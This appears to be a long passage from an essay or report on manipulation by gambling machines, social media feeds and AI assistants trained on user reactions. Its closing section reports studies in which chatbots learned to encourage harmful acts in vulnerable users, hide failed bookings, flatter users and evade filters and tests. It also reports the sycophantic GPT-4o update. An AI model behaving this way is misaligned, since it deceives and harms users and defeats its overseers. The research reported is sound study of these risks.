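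*Can AI help casinos cut down on problem gambling?* (2022) describes a system by the company Mindway that assigns each player a colour, from green to blood red. It looks for changes in colour so that a casino can act when someone moves from green to yellow. Mindway's Kjærgaard says casinos concentrate on players who are already blood red. Brett Abarbanel, a gambling researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, thinks the hardest step is explaining the finding to the player. Players are unlikely to welcome a message saying that an algorithm suspects they have a gambling problem.

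Schellinck and Schrans (2022), who have built risk models from loyalty data, think such data greatly improve the prospects of finding and helping people at risk. They also see legitimate concerns about how to put the models into practice and evaluate them. A model can identify the right people without helping them, since a player who gets a warning may ignore it or move to another casino. The number of warnings a casino sends is therefore weak evidence of whether they work. A more useful measure compares the later losses of players who received a warning with those of similar players who did not. Those losses have to be counted across all the places where they gamble, so one casino's own data aren't enough.

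The evidence that protective tracking can detect problem gambling is thus stronger than the evidence that it reduces harm. Changing the machine avoids some of these difficulties. Playing an unpleasant sound when a loss is disguised as a win requires no model of the individual, and it reaches every player just when they might mistake the loss for a win. The effect of these sounds on long-term losses is also unproven, because the Waterloo students played for about an hour at most and couldn't lose their own money.

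### What courts have said

Courts have mostly declined to forbid companies from encouraging customers they know can't stop. In *Caesars Riverboat Casino v. Kephart* (2010), an Indiana casino sued a woman over $125,000 that she had gambled away in one night. She countersued, saying that the casino had lured her with free accommodation and food although it knew she was a compulsive gambler. The Supreme Court of Indiana held that the casino had no common-law duty to protect her from her own gambling. The state already had a scheme under which she could have asked casinos to bar her.

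English courts have reached similar results. New Law Journal's *Test case on duty of care owed to problem gamblers fails* (2025) reports that the Court of Appeal dismissed a claim by Lee Gibson, a property millionaire who lost more than £1.4 million with the betting company Betfair. He argued that Betfair knew or ought to have known he was a problem gambler and should have stopped him.

In November 2026 the High Court dismissed a claim over the suicide of another Betfair customer, Luke Ashton. His family had accused the company of targeting him and worsening his addiction, as The Irish Times (2026) reported in *Flutter’s Betfair unit targeted gambling addict*. The judge found that Betfair owed Ashton no duty of care, and *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that he refused to create one from the regulator's code. The ruling doesn't exclude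 such a duty in every case, but *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) reports that it limits when a company can be held to have known about a customer's disorder.

The case closest to steering concerned consent to tracking and marketing. A man known in court as RTM gambled with Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. The company built a profile of him, mainly from his transactions, and sent him personalised offers. He said this made him gamble and lose more. In 2025 a High Court judge ruled in his favour. He had ticked the consent boxes, but she found that his craving to gamble had impaired his choice so much that he hadn't consented freely.

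The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2026. Lord Justice Warby's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) holds that consent in data protection law is objective, so neither the customer's state of mind nor what the company knew about it is relevant. The company has to show that the customer clearly signalled agreement, and that the signal was specific, informed, unambiguous and freely given. Whether it was freely given depends on how the company presented the choice and on its general relationship with its customers.

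Warby's main reason is that no company could comply with the alternative. However well it designed its forms, some customers would have an addiction it couldn't detect, and its dealings with them would be unlawful. Businesses selling alcohol would face the same problem, as would a company whose customer ticked a box because a blackmailer told them to. He adds that the law generally treats competent adults' decisions as binding, even when they are unwise or irrational, and that protecting problem gamblers more fully is a matter for Parliament.

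RTM's case must go back to the High Court, according to the Court of Appeal's summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), and his claims that the company used his data unfairly are still undecided. Warby suggests that using someone's data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something had overborne that person's will. A further appeal on consent would need the Supreme Court's permission, according to *RTM v Bonne Terre* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

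These rulings concern legal duties and valid consent, so they don't settle whether any company exploited anyone. They do show that when a test depends on what a company knew, tracking makes it harder for the company to claim ignorance. But if knowing about an addiction makes a company liable, it may prefer not to look for the signs, even while it studies the same customer's spending closely. A test of what the company *should* have known reduces that temptation, as long as courts consider the data the company already had.

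### Don't adults choose this entertainment?

Defenders of the industry can reply that adults gamble because they enjoy it, and that paying for excitement is no stranger than paying to see a horror film. Some evidence supports this. Gambling is harmless fun for many people, and researchers estimate that around 0.6% of Canadians have a gambling problem. In the Brantford study, 76% of players preferred the 20-line game, which cost them no more than the one-line game. Some players may also know exactly what the jingles mean and like them anyway. Graydon and colleagues showed students a seven-minute tutorial that covered the displays of money bet and money paid, and most of the students still chose a game with disguised losses.

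The reply is weaker as a defense of particular features. Someone can choose an evening of slots without choosing to be wrong about how often they are winning. The celebration fails the test of fit from the nine questions because it makes a loss feel like a win. Disclosure might not remove that feeling, but it would let players decide whether they wanted it. Students who played the noisy machine first gave it ratings that suggest designers could provide much of the fun without disguising losses as wins.

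Choice is also a poor defence when revenue comes from people who have trouble controlling their gambling. Scarfe and colleagues cite one estimate that about 62% of slot machine revenue in Ontario comes from problem gamblers. Even if that figure is too high, a casino can satisfy most of its customers and still earn much of its money from people who wish they could stop. Asking such people at the time whether they want the casino's marketing reveals little about whether it exploits them. In RTM's case, the High Court judge accepted that he wanted the marketing he received and perhaps craved it.

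### Testing harm and vulnerability

The criteria of harm and vulnerability should be easiest to apply to gambling, since losses are measurable and addiction is a recognised disorder. The worst cases meet both criteria. For example, a luck ambassador who keeps a compulsive gambler at the machine for another hour uses that person's weakness and leaves them worse off.

Vulnerability is hard to define, however. Disguised losses rely on a mental shortcut that novices, regular players and psychology students all share. A criterion that counts weaknesses everyone has would exclude very little, because so much advertising uses them, while one that counts only disorders such as addiction would leave out what the machine does to most of its users. Protective software also depends on vulnerability, because it is designed to detect people who are losing control.

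Someone who gambles to escape depression may lose $50 and gain three hours of relief. Whether the machine harmed them depends on how the evening would have gone without it and whether the relief makes the next day worse. Average losses can also hide a system's purpose, as the bonus pot illustrates.

Suppose a machine takes 20-cent bets and pays back 85%, the minimum in Ontario, while a further 5% goes into a bonus pot. A player always leaves when she is $15 down. Ignoring luck, she loses three cents a spin and reaches her limit after 500 spins, when the pot holds $5. The machine pays her the $5 and she continues. Each time she reaches her limit again, she gets a smaller bonus from the refilled pot, until she leaves $15 down after about 750 spins in total. On an ordinary machine that pays back 90%, she would lose two cents a spin and also leave $15 down after 750 spins, so by that comparison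 the bonus pot has done her no harm.

But the casino gained nothing extra from her either, because it took $15 in both cases. The timing of the bonus brings in more money only from players who break their limit, either by losing $20 or $30 or by coming back sooner than they would have. Software that maximised revenue would identify those players and spend its bonuses on them. It would therefore select people with poor control over their gambling, even if it wasn't designed to look for them and its records contained no measure of addiction.

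A system's objective therefore matters as well as the harm it has caused. Harm may become visible only after people have lost a great deal, but the objective indicates whom the system will target and what it will do as it collects more data about them. A revenue-maximising system that has harmed nobody so far is still selecting for people who can be pushed past their limits. A protective system can harm someone by mistake, for example by embarrassing a customer who had no problem, but the mistake does not serve its objective, which is a reason to correct it.

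Software could protect the same player using the same estimate of when she will quit. She could set her $15 limit at home, and the machine could remind her of it at $12 and end the session at $15. This loop aims for a target instead of a maximum, and she chose the target when the machine wasn't influencing her.

How well such a system protects players depends largely on who adjusts it afterwards. If the 62% estimate is roughly right, a casino loses some of its best business each time it successfully helps a problem gambler. A casino that had to intervene only with "high-risk" players could set the threshold so high that almost nobody reached it, and its software would still look protective. A regulator would have to check where the casino had set the threshold and whether anyone had changed it after seeing its effect on revenue.

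## Do recommender systems change moods and preferences?

The best way to test whether recommender systems change moods and preferences is to alter what some people see in their own feeds and compare them with people whose feeds stay the same. These experiments show that a feed can change how people feel while they are reading it. There is much weaker evidence that the feeling lasts or that feeds change what people like.

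### Hiding emotional posts on Facebook

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and another saw fewer negative ones. Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. Each time someone opened their feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Two control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

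The researchers then counted the emotional words in what participants wrote themselves. The changes, in percentage points of all words written, were:

| Posts that Facebook hid | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

Hiding positive posts led people to write one fewer positive word per 1,000 words. The average participant wrote fewer than 200 words that week, so writing 1,000 would have taken over a month. The differences were statistically significant only because each group had about 155,000 people.

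Kramer and colleagues conclude that emotions spread through text alone, but they measured the words people posted rather than how people felt. A post that says "not happy" contains a positive word, and people may match the tone of what they read without sharing the mood. Kramer and colleagues argue that this can't be simple mimicry, because hiding negative posts also made people write more positive words. But someone matching the overall tone of the feed might do that too.

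The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer than theirs. A system rewarded for getting people to post could therefore earn more reward by showing them emotional posts, especially happy ones, whether or not anyone at the company cared about their mood.

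The publication caused a dispute over consent. The researchers had written that all users gave informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Cornell University, where two of them had worked, decided that its ethics rules for research on people didn't apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules on such research. But he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. His concern was reasonable, because agreeing to a general policy when joining a website is very different from agreeing to have friends' happy posts hidden for a week.

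### Reordering political posts

Later, researchers found a way to change people's feeds with their permission and without the platform's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) asked 1,256 American users of X to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds before the posts appeared. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

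After three days without changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and in the other it added flagged posts from other participants' feeds. In short surveys inside the feed, participants rated how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt, from 0 to 100.

Pushing the posts down lowered anger by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7. Adding posts raised anger by 5.1 points and sadness by 4.4. Neither change affected calm or excitement. These results are better evidence about mood than Facebook's word counts, because the researchers asked people how they felt while they read.

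A survey the day after the experiment found no significant differences in emotion, and Piccardi and colleagues infer that the effects were probably short-lived. But that survey measured emotion more crudely, asking how often people had felt each emotion on social media over the past week, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all the time". The week of reordering still had a small effect on attitudes toward the other party. On a 100-degree scale, people who had seen fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

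About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience on X, although they had installed it for a study. A feed can evidently steer people without their noticing, even when they know someone may be altering it.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects build up over time. They assigned 9,386 people to either their usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. Some rankings promoted posts that showed compassion or curiosity, one inserted news from a range of credible sources, and another added posts that contradicted stereotypes of each party. Together, the five rankings reduced the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, but had no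 detectable effect on wellbeing.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones, and far fewer people answered the final survey than the first, so the study could have missed a real effect. But if a feed's effect on mood built up strongly, six months should have been long enough to see some sign of it. The average is also a poor guide to how a small group of unusually sensitive users responded, and the gambling studies suggest that such a group could matter more than everyone else combined.

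### Ratings that follow the recommendation

Preferences are easier to change than one might expect, at least for a few minutes. Many sites show a predicted rating next to each film or song and later ask users for their own rating. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) describes laboratory experiments on whether the predicted rating affects the user's. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research that followed.

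In a typical experiment, researchers randomly raise or lower the predicted rating shown to participants, who then watch or listen to the item and rate it themselves. Raising the prediction by one star raises the participant's own rating by about 0.35 stars. The effect appears for films, television programmes, songs and jokes, even ones the participant has only just finished, so vague memory can't be the whole explanation. When participants could name their own price for a song, up to 99 cents, one extra star in the prediction raised what they would pay by almost 20%, even though they had listened to a sample first.

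A shift of that size can reverse a ranking. Suppose a listener would give one song 3.6 stars and another 3.4. If the site raises its predicted rating for the second song by one star, the listener will give that song about 3.75 and rank it first. This is an induced preference shift under the comparative definition, though it may be very brief. Adomavicius and colleagues note that hardly any research has tested whether the bias lasts a day, let alone a month.

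The error also makes the software look better than it is. If the software predicts four stars for a film the user would otherwise give three, the user gives 3.35, so the recorded error is 0.65 stars instead of 1. Krueger and colleagues argued that a recommender can score well by making its users more predictable, and here the software does so without planning or learning anything. The company then uses the distorted ratings to train the next version.

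The bias comes more from the displayed number than from the recommendation. Lists of recommended items without ratings produced no detectable bias. Showing the prediction as a graphic reduced the bias, but none of the seven displays tested eliminated it. These experiments therefore apply to shops and film sites that show a predicted score, but provide little evidence about video feeds that just play the next clip.

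### Do feeds change lasting tastes?

The strongest field evidence concerns politics. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic feed, which selects and orders posts, or the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed.

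Among those people, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved political opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. How someone ranks policy issues is a preference even in the narrow sense. The switch didn't significantly change their party allegiance, hostility to the other party or wellbeing.

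Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the conservative activists whom users had started following because of the algorithm. Users kept following them after it was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. If that is right, earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram and found no change in political attitudes may have missed the effect because the algorithm had already changed whom users followed.

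This account is plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether the newly converted users kept their opinions after returning to a chronological feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who never left the default. And political opinions are not tastes in the everyday sense, so the result may not apply to music or comedy.

There is less evidence on cultural taste. Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, gave listeners a tool for exploring a genre of their choice on Spotify. Over six weeks, their most-played tracks shifted somewhat toward that genre. Because the listeners chose the genre themselves, the study shows that recommendations can support a change someone wants, but not that a recommender can give people a taste they never asked for.

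In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube that showed some people more partisan recommendations, and could not detect any polarising effect on their attitudes. A short study on an imitation site can't rule out slow change, but it counts against the idea that a few sessions with a biased feed will radicalise an ordinary viewer.

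A feed could also affect tastes by preventing them from forming. Samsun Knight imagines an algorithm that controlled all music discovery in 1978. It tries early hip-hop on fans of disco and funk, who need several hearings to appreciate it. Engagement is low at first, so the algorithm stops promoting the genre, which never finds an audience. The company's data wouldn't show the loss, because the prediction that these listeners wouldn't engage was correct. Nobody has measured how often real feeds do this.

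### Long sessions and small benefits

Even if feeds mostly leave tastes alone, engagement may not measure those tastes accurately. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan explain why by imagining a company that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only their engagement. Its users have inconsistent preferences. An impulsive self reacts to the next item, while a reflective self decides whether the whole visit was worthwhile and whether to come back.

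A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose the first item in a session is worth 10 points to the reflective self and each later one is worth 1. Every item also takes time that the user could have spent on something worth 2. The reflective self would like to stop after one item, but after each item there is some chance that impulse carries the user on to the next:

| Chance that impulse carries the user on | Average items per session | Average net value of a session |
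|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | −1 |

As the feed becomes harder to put down, sessions grow longer and less valuable. At 90%, the average session has negative value, so a reflective self who understands this deletes the app. The company sees engagement rise from two items to five, then fall to zero after one more apparent improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues' model produces the same pattern, in which users suddenly go "cold turkey".

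The company could also lengthen sessions by improving the later items. If each were worth 3 instead of 1, the reflective self would be glad to stay, and a session of ten items would be worth 17 points. A ten-item session can therefore be worth 17 or −1, and the company can't tell which from the viewing record alone. Under this model, engagement isn't necessarily a bad measure, but interpreting it requires knowing why people stayed.

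In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues showed 806 Twitter users posts from their engagement-ranked timeline and posts they would have seen in a chronological one, and asked them about each post. Among political posts, 62% of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those from the chronological timeline, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they did not prefer the political posts it chose. Reranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but may also have increased the amount of content that agreed with users' existing views.

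*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a twelve-week experiment on habits with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. It tracked their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their daily use over 20 days. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Part of people's use was evidently a habit, which weakened when they interrupted it.

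To test for self-control problems, the researchers let other participants set daily time limits on their own future use. Although they weren't paid to set limits, their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People whose use already matched their considered wishes would have no reason to limit it in advance. Combining these results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions and doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, since people can also open a chronological feed too often.

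### The companies' reply

Platforms can answer that they stopped relying on clicks years ago. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that the company asks viewers to give videos they have watched one to five stars. It counts the time spent watching as valuable only if they give four or five, and it trains software to predict how viewers who weren't surveyed would answer. Companies also run long tests. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking.

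These measures help against clickbait but are less useful against overlong sessions. A viewer could honestly give four stars to each of thirty videos and still regret the evening. Long tests are also inconclusive, because people come back out of habit as well as satisfaction. In the invented example, when a feed moves from the first row of the table to the second, each session loses almost half its value, but users keep coming back because it is still worth 4 points to them. Retention figures would not show the loss, however long the test ran.

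Long tests catch some mistakes that short ones miss. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging instead, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The paper attributes this to the recommender, which learned from people's responses to the campaign and changed the mix of content in their feeds. A company that checked only the immediate response could have mistaken the campaign for a success.

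Regulators and courts have begun to examine these designs as possible sources of harm. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It pointed to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender, and said the company had not properly assessed the risk of compulsive use. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. The Commission's finding is not a final decision, and the jury's verdict doesn't bind courts hearing similar claims. Both cases concern a product's whole design, so neither establishes how much harm the ranking does by itself.

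### Intent and endorsement on feeds

A feed can make users angry even if no engineer intends it to. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that the political posts they flagged as hostile got no more engagement than milder ones. Ranking by engagement could therefore fill a feed with political posts, including hostile ones, and make people angrier as a side effect, even though the hostility doesn't increase engagement.

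Under the test of intent, a recommender system intends users' anger if they click on hostile posts because they are angry, but not if they would click just as often without getting angry. The experiments don't separate these two cases, and outsiders can't retrain a company's system to find out, so the test is hard for a regulator or a user to apply.

The campaign that backfired is a harder case for the criterion. The platform meant the campaign to do good, and the recommender adapted to the behaviour it produced. No person or software clearly intended the result, but a recommender rewarded for engagement has an incentive to keep whatever raises it. Asking about incentives therefore identifies a problem that asking about intent would miss. It is unknown whether a working recommender goes further and learns to change its users deliberately, as the software of Kasirzadeh and Evans did in simulation.

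Endorsement looks more promising, because many feed users choose one thing and say they want another. The participants who set limits on their own phones gave a clear sign that they didn't endorse their usual behaviour. But *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* points out that someone can enjoy a guilty pleasure, and wish they didn't, without wanting to lose it in future. It suggests telling users what the system has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and letting them say whether that matches their wider preferences.

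Liang and Willemsen's listeners chose a genre before the recommendations started, so their approval can't be a product of the change. The users whose politics shifted on X never had that choice. They might well approve of their new opinions now, but Bob also approved of his once he believed in conspiracy theories, so later approval may be a product of the change. A penalty on every shift in preferences would ignore this difference and count against the music tool as much as against X.

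The criterion applies to well-meant steering too. Stray and colleagues chose rankings that they hoped would make people less hostile, and to a small extent they succeeded. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those whose feeds gained news or posts that challenged stereotypes. They had agreed to take part in a study, and perhaps most would accept a slightly worse experience if it made them less hostile towards their neighbours. Someone would have to ask them, because the time they spent on the platforms, which fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose on X, doesn't show whether they would.

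## Do AI assistants learn to steer feelings when trained on users' reactions?

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among items that other people have made, an AI assistant writes a new message for one person, just after reading what that person said. If a company trains it on how people react, it can learn to write whatever gets a good reaction, including things that are false or bad for the reader. In simulations, models learn this quickly and even single out vulnerable users. The effects published so far from real products are milder, with some assistants becoming more cheerful and agreeable or keeping people talking for longer.

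### Conversations and new versions

An assistant can be part of two feedback loops, a fast one in conversation and a slow one in training. In conversation, a user might write that she can't face work tomorrow. The model replies to suit the mood her words suggest, and her next message shows how she took it. But the conversation alone doesn't give the model a target mood. It may console her simply because people consoled each other in the text it learned from. If the model has an objective, that objective comes from training.

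The slow loop runs from one version of the model to the next. A company collects users' reactions to the current version and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well people will react to a given reply. The company then trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. It releases the new version, which tends to do whatever the training rewarded, and collects more reactions.

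Three companies have described using real users' reactions to shape their assistants' replies. Meta trained a model on heart emojis, and OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Chai Research built reward models from conversation length, requests for a different reply, and star ratings, but used them only to choose among draft replies. Researchers at Tencent and Alibaba have trained models on the emotions of simulated users, but their papers don't report using these models in products. Companies don't have to disclose their training signals, so others may also use real users' reactions.

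### Longer chats and more hearts

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made its bots more engaging. In the simplest version, a reward model learned to predict whether the user would answer a reply. The bot drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. The language model that wrote the drafts stayed the same. With the best reward models, conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of new users who kept returning rose by more than 30%.

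The researchers assume that people talk for longer when they find a bot engaging. But under the simplest labels, the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure, so a kind "sleep well" that leaves the user content gets the same label as an insult that makes them close the app.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a model on the hearts that people leave on the Meta AI chatbot's replies. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because they predict retention. Users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

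Meta combined three rewards, weighted 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted heart reactions from users. In a live test, the version with a hearts weight of 0.1 got 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with a weight of 0.3 got 28% more. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Both versions trained with the hearts reward scored lower on helpfulness and safety in Meta's own tests, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The hearts reward also penalized some appropriate refusals, since people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot turns them down.

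When Meta's researchers optimised too hard for heart reactions, the model began repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant chat, so the model had learned to say goodbye. Meta's labels encouraged goodbyes while Chai's penalised them, but neither set measured whether the user was ready to stop.

### Simulated users who reward harm

Neither company's results show what a model would learn from people who reward harmful replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with users played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to make the best-rated conversations more likely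 and the worst-rated ones less likely, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising. There were four settings:

| Setting | What users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs or stealing | To encourage it, sometimes with advice on how |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed, which they couldn't see | To claim that the booking had worked, or talk them out of the trip |
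| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | Later replies, if they had taken the step and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the step |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in nearly every setting. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so the manipulation didn't depend on long-range planning. Training over as many as ten exchanges was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm.

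The setting with risky first steps comes closest to an induced preference shift. The user arrives undecided, the model tips the decision, and the user then rates the model more highly because the experience was pleasant. The rating comes from a person the system has already changed, as does Bob's approval of conspiracy content.

At first, every simulated user gave ratings that a model could exploit. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that most users were independent and rated harmful encouragement poorly, while a minority were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the vulnerable users' descriptions didn't call them gullible. Treating the two groups differently earns the model the highest total rating.

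Williams and colleagues point out that this is harder with paid raters, because a model usually has no information about them. It can only learn what works on raters on average, whereas a user's messages reveal much more about that user.

Targeting also makes the problem harder to detect by sampling conversations. If a model misbehaves with all of the vulnerable 2% of users and nobody else, a random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance of including none of them. Standard tests are even less reliable, because their questions may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. On public tests of toxic language and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy), the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model.

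### Why the fixes fell short

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the model had become safer.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, and a stricter five-point scale of harm. They also tried training the assistant against the removed conversations. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to misbehave from the borderline ones that remained. In the other two settings, the filter missed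 much of the harm.

The booking assistant shows what can happen when a filter catches only the obvious cases. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, a lie the user would eventually discover, and learned to influence whether the user wanted the trip, with questions such as whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. If the user gives up the trip, the failed booking no longer causes a bad rating.

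Reading the model's written reasoning didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers let it reason before replying, that reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the users' reactions. They also call the setting with risky first steps unrealistic. They reply that only a few real people need to react this way for a model to target them. That makes targeting possible in a real product, but it doesn't show that the signal would be strong enough to learn from. If 2% of Meta's users were vulnerable and left hearts as often as everyone else, their hearts would appear on one reply in 50,000. A very large service could still collect many of these hearts, but they would be mixed with far more from other people.

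Later research suggests that training can also make a model more responsive to its beliefs about what is rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed the two. A late version broke a promise to be honest 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

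This resembles the earlier test of intent, which changes an action's effects and checks whether the behaviour changes. The graders in this experiment scored tasks rather than feelings. But if users' approval is the reward, a model with this tendency might seek approval even where it conflicts with the user's interests.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It could therefore strengthen whatever feelings users brought to the conversation, including bad ones.

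The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. This early assessment covered several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

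OpenAI's checks before release then failed to catch the problem. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when users' reactions looked good.

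This case supports part of what Williams and colleagues found. Users' approval pushed a real assistant toward agreement, and the usual tests missed it. But OpenAI describes a general change in behaviour and gives no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable people. The company recognised the problem within days, though a fault that appeared only with a small group might have lasted much longer.

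### The cost of a warm tone

Meta's users gave more hearts to replies with a warmer tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth by itself makes a model less reliable. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the same meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, without using anyone's ratings.

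The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

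To test whether warmth was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more so. Instructing a model to be warm also reduced accuracy, but less consistently. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge.

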